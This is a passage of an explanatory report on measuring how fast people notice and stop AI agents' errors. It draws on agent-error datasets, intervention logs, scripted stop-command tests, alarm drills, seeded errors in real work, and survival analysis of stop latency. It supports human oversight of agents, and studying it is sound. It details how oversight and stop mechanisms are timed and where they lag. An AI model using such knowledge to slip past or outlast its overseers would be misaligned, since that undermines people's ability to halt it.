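For each error, they labelled up to three steps. Onset is the first step at which the error appears in the record. Recognition is the earliest step at which the agent acknowledges the error or acts to correct it. Recovery is the earliest step at which the screen or page shows that the agent has resolved the error. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search.

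Two language models marked the errors independently. Automatic checks then looked for contradictions, and three researchers each reviewed every label, seeing the models' answers but not one another's. Where the two models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Resolved without help | 659 (55%) | 66 (33%) |
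| Median time from onset to recovery | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Longest time from onset to recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent resolved the error without any visible sign of recognising it. When it did recognise a desktop error, it resolved the error within two more steps 73% of the time.

ReInBench counts steps, which vary in length. Two steps take about ten seconds for a coding agent running quick commands, but more than a minute and a half for the screen agent that Abhyankar and colleagues timed at 48 seconds a step. Clock times from the same runs would not be a good substitute, because most of the runs come from OSWorld, a test whose software waits two seconds after every action, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). No one was supervising the agents in ReInBench, so the dataset can show how long an error lasted but not how long a person would have taken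 to notice it.

Experts also disagree about where errors begin. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive step in 110 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and at least two of them chose the same step in only 86 runs. Agreement was almost perfect on another test, so the difficulty depends on the task. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on the step where a failure began, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Language models disagree too. In *ReCast* (2026), three models named the same step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, and people had to decide 384 runs in which no two models agreed.

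At five seconds a step, a three-step disagreement is 15 seconds, longer than the total latency of nine seconds estimated earlier for a person with an alarm.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guesswork by building tasks whose correct values are known at every step. It compares a failed run with those values to find the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and that caused the task to fail. Human annotators check the result and mark the first step at which the error becomes evident, which is close to the first visible sign in the table above.

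In 619 failed runs by six agents, the error became evident a median of 17 steps after it began. In 361 runs it became evident only at the last step, and in 17 it never did. One agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished. A user who knows what they asked for may notice an error sooner than these figures imply, for instance if the agent orders nine trophies instead of ten.

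### Recording when people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded people supervising an agent, which ReInBench lacks, but did not mark the agent's errors as ReInBench does. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. Ten tasks were assigned, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The software logged every action, when it happened and whether the person or the agent took it.

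Guo and colleagues counted each unbroken series of human steps as one intervention. They measured how often each user intervened, how many steps the user took, whether the user handed control back, and where in the run the human steps came. They calculated position by dividing the step number by the total number of steps in the run, so step 6 of 8 scores 0.75.

| Average per task | Set tasks | Tasks users chose |
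|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Person's steps | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent's time | 93.1 s | 71.7 s |
| Person's time | 23.9 s | 13.8 s |

These averages imply about 500 human steps over the 400 runs, but the paper gives a total of 1,476 and does not explain the difference.

The users fell into four groups. The first hardly ever intervened. The second intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. The third intervened often and took turns with the agent. The fourth intervened earlier and briefly, then handed control back. Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict interventions. In the test data, people intervened at 37 of 251 steps. The best model predicted eight of these interventions, and its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as always predicting no intervention.

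We can't calculate a delay from this dataset without knowing when each error began. An intervention late in a run may be a quick response to a late error or a slow response to an early one. Users also intervened many times to add a preference or get past a page the agent couldn't handle, rather than to correct an error. Participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the dataset may leave out the worst runs.

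However, the logs contain clock times. If annotators marked when errors began in these 400 runs, the way Duan and colleagues did, they could calculate the seconds between each error and the corrective intervention. That would be an easy first measurement of notice time and response time combined, although the users were taking part in a study and watching fairly short tasks.

### Testing the stop command with a script

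Take-effect time is the easiest part to measure because it doesn't require a person. A script starts the agent on a harmless job that leaves a regular trace, such as adding a line to a file on another computer ten times a second. After a random delay, the script sends the stop command and records the time. The last line in the file shows when the agent's last effect occurred, to within a tenth of a second.

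Stop latency depends on what the agent was doing, so the test should cover each case separately: the model writing, a command running, a command running in the background, a request in transit to another company's server, and sub-agents working. It should also cover every way people stop agents, including typed messages. The script has to keep monitoring long after the trace ends, because a background job may pause and start again.

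Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If all 100 stops in a test work, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. A script can run thousands of trials overnight, whereas a test with people might include a few dozen.

### Drills with an alarm

The team can measure response time with a drill, in which it triggers an alarm and times how long a person takes to give the stop command. People should know that drills happen but not when. Some alarms should be false so that people don't learn to press stop without looking, and the team should record wrong stops as well as slow ones.

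Drills on a quiet day with one agent will make stop latency look shorter than it would be in real use. Raftari asks for a realistic workload, with several agents running at once. He also suggests mixing forbidden or vaguely worded requests into those that agents send for approval, and measuring how often reviewers correctly reject them, how long the reviewers take and how heavy their workload is.

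*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. A sudden rise would be a warning that a surge of alerts was overwhelming the reviewers. The measure includes more than response time because it runs until the fix is complete, but a company could easily also record when somebody halted the agent.

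### Seeded errors during real work

Planting an error in ordinary work is the only way to test the whole interval, including the time a person takes to notice the error. The planted error has to resemble the mistakes agents actually make. Hu and colleagues found that 57% of the errors in their failed runs were failures of planning or perception, such as working on the wrong year's records, and 19% were failures of execution, such as clicking the wrong button. In an older dataset of artificial errors, about 71% were failures of execution. People may notice a wrong click far sooner than a plausible search of the wrong year's records.

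Hu and colleagues replayed a real failed run up to a chosen point and let another agent continue from there. A team could do the same with a person watching. The error would be real, the team would know when it began, and the agent could respond normally once the person intervened.

A seeded error must not cause real damage. The agent can work on a copy of the project, and a time limit can end the run if nobody stops it. The limit also ends the measurement, so it should be at least about ten minutes. That is still too short to measure how long someone at lunch takes to stop the agent, but it will show how many people take longer than the limit.

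As in the driving experiments, participants who expect an error will look for one. After learning that one of their solutions had failed, a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Another put in less effort than they would have at work because the tasks "felt low stakes". Suspicion makes people look quicker than they are and low stakes make them look slower, but nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

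People are less suspicious when seeded errors are rare. In that experiment, four of the six tasks contained a defect. If a developer instead gives an agent 20 jobs a day, 20 days a month, and the team seeds one error per developer each month, the developer meets a seeded error in one of every 400 jobs. Forty developers would supply 40 measurements in the first month, all from people who had not yet met a seeded error. A smaller team could reach 40 by testing the same people repeatedly, but should report each person's first error separately.

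Consent is harder to obtain at work than in a laboratory. People can't agree to a particular seeded error without learning about it, but they can agree beforehand that some will occur over the next few months. They should be able to refuse without consequences, which is a concern when an employer runs the test. The team should also tell them as soon as each test is over, and it needs to decide who sees the data. If managers can look up an individual's stopping time, people will watch their agents more closely during the test or refuse to take part.

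Guo and colleagues let their participants decide which logs to share. This protects privacy, but people may withhold runs that embarrass them. A better compromise is to collect every seeded run and remove names before anyone analyses the data.

### What the stop-signal task adds

Psychologists have long used the stop-signal task to study how quickly people can stop an action. Participants respond as fast as they can to a signal, for example by pressing the left or right key when an arrow appears. In some trials, often one in four, a tone follows the arrow, and they must not press either key. When a participant stops successfully, there is no key press to time.

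Gordon Logan and William Cowan solved this problem in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (1984). They treated each trial as a race between two independent processes, one that leads to the keypress and one that cancels it. Let $d$ be the delay between the arrow and the tone, and $R$ the time a person needs to stop after the tone. Let $G(t)$ be the share of ordinary trials in which the person has pressed a key by time $t$. The keypress wins the race if it would come before $d + R$. The share $p$ of trials in which the person fails to stop is therefore $G(d+R)$, which gives

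$$R = G^{-1}(p) - d$$

Suppose a participant presses a key when an arrow appears, but tries to stop if a tone follows. When the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, they fail to stop half the time. If half of their ordinary keypresses come within 450 milliseconds of the arrow, their stopping time is 450 minus 250, or 200 milliseconds. Healthy young adults typically take 200 to 250 milliseconds to stop.

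That figure does not apply to agents, because the participants cancel their own movement in response to a clear signal, which an agent's user rarely gets. The user is still in a race, though, because the stop has to take effect before the harm occurs, as in the earlier formulas for a late stop.

The method of varying the delay also applies here. A team could seed errors that cause a simulated harm after different delays and record only whether the person stopped the agent first. If 30% of people stop the agent before a harm at 30 seconds and 55% before one at two minutes, then about 30% of stop latencies are under 30 seconds and about 55% are under two minutes. This works even if the logs lack exact times. It requires hiding the deadline from people, because seeing it would probably hurry them, as it does drivers.

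Expecting a test also changes how people behave in stop-signal experiments. They tend to delay their keypresses in case a tone comes, so researchers tell them not to wait and check that they have not slowed down. Later versions of the model also allow for trials in which the person never begins to stop, which may be the most common case with agents.

### Counting errors that nobody stopped

A log of interruptions contains only the errors that somebody stopped, not those that ran to the end of the job. The logged errors are likely to be the obvious ones and the ones made while the user was watching, so the average delay in the log will be too short.

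The median of completed stops can understate stop latency because it leaves out people who never stopped the agent. Suppose 40 developers each encounter one planted error in a ten-minute test, and 22 of them stop the agent and 18 don't. The 11th and 12th fastest stops take 46 and 52 seconds, so the median of the 22 stops is 49 seconds. But it takes 230 seconds, the time of the 20th stop, for half of all 40 developers to stop the agent.

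Statisticians have a set of methods for such data, survival analysis, which grew out of studies of how long patients live. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, and the researchers know only that they lived at least that long. Such a case is called censored. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, keeps censored cases in the count for as long as somebody was observing them:

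$$U(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{s_i}{n_i}\right)$$

$U(t)$ is the share of errors not yet stopped at time $t$, $s_i$ is the number of stops at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of errors still running and under observation just before $t_i$. The median stop latency is the time when $U(t)$ falls to one half.

The formula matters when observation ends early for some cases. By 65 seconds, 13 developers had stopped the agent and 27 of the 40 errors (67.5%) were still running. Suppose the recording then failed for six of the 18 developers who never stopped the agent. Only 21 errors would remain under observation, so the next stop would count as one out of 21 instead of one out of 27.

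| Treatment of the six lost recordings | Median reached at | Median stop latency |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 17th stop | 115 s |
| Count them until the recording failed | 19th stop | 175 s |
| Assume that nobody stopped the agent | 20th stop | 230 s |

Leaving them out is the worst choice, since it discards six people who had certainly not reacted within 65 seconds.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the end of observation is unrelated to how soon the person would have stopped the agent. That is reasonable when a recording fails, but not when the agent finishes its job with the error in place. Nobody can stop that agent any more, so the team should count the error as never stopped. If the agent corrected itself, no stop was necessary, and the team should report the case as a separate outcome.

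Published recovery times need the same correction. The two-step median for desktop tasks in ReInBench covers only the errors that agents resolved. The median over all 1,202 desktop errors is the 601st-fastest of the 659 recoveries, which is among the slowest tenth. Web tasks have no such median, because agents resolved only a third of the errors.

### What to report

Driving researchers have measured takeover time inconsistently. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 71 studies and lists ten different end points for it. The steering wheel angle that counted as a takeover was 0.25 degrees in one study and 10 degrees in another. Some researchers used "reaction time" for the time until the first manoeuvre, and others for the time until the driver's hands were on the wheel.

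Agent research has begun to diverge in the same way. *AIR* (2026), which tests software for handling agent incidents, uses "response time" to mean the time the software takes to contain and repair the damage, with no person involved.

Cao and colleagues divide a driver's response to a takeover request into three stages and name a measure for each step, timed from the request. In the orientation stage, the driver looks at the road and starts to move. In the initialisation stage, the driver decides what to do and makes the first deliberate manoeuvre. The execution stage lasts until the manoeuvre is complete. They pair these times with measures of quality, such as how close the car came to a collision.

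A report on stopping agents could use the same structure and give the start and end of the notice time, response time and take-effect time. To describe the quality of the stop, it could say whether the person stopped the right agent, how many changes were left half finished and how long the repair took.

The main figures are the median and 95th percentile of the stop latency, in seconds and in actions, and the share of errors that nobody stopped. A real test should count the actions in the log. For the invented test, with all recordings intact and assuming 12 actions a minute, the figures would look like this.

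| Figure | From the 22 stops only | From all 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median latency | 49 s | 230 s |
| Median overrun | 10 actions | 46 actions |
| 95th percentile of latency | 310 s | not reached in 10 minutes |
| 95th percentile of overrun | 62 actions | not reached in 10 minutes |
| Errors never stopped | does not appear | 45% |

Stop latency has a 95th percentile only if people stop at least 95% of the errors. Otherwise the correct entry is "not reached", along with the length of the test. Small samples also make the estimates uncertain. With 40 errors, a measured share of 45% is compatible with a true share of about 31% to 60%.

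The report also has to include what people were doing when the error began. The team can often tell from whether the agent's window was in front and when the person last used the mouse or keyboard. Suppose 24 of the 40 developers were watching, and 20 of them made the 20 fastest stops. The median over all 24 of their errors is 52 seconds, and 17% were never stopped. Only two of the 16 developers who were away stopped the agent, so 88% of their errors were never stopped and the group has no median. Reporting only the combined median of 230 seconds would hide this difference.
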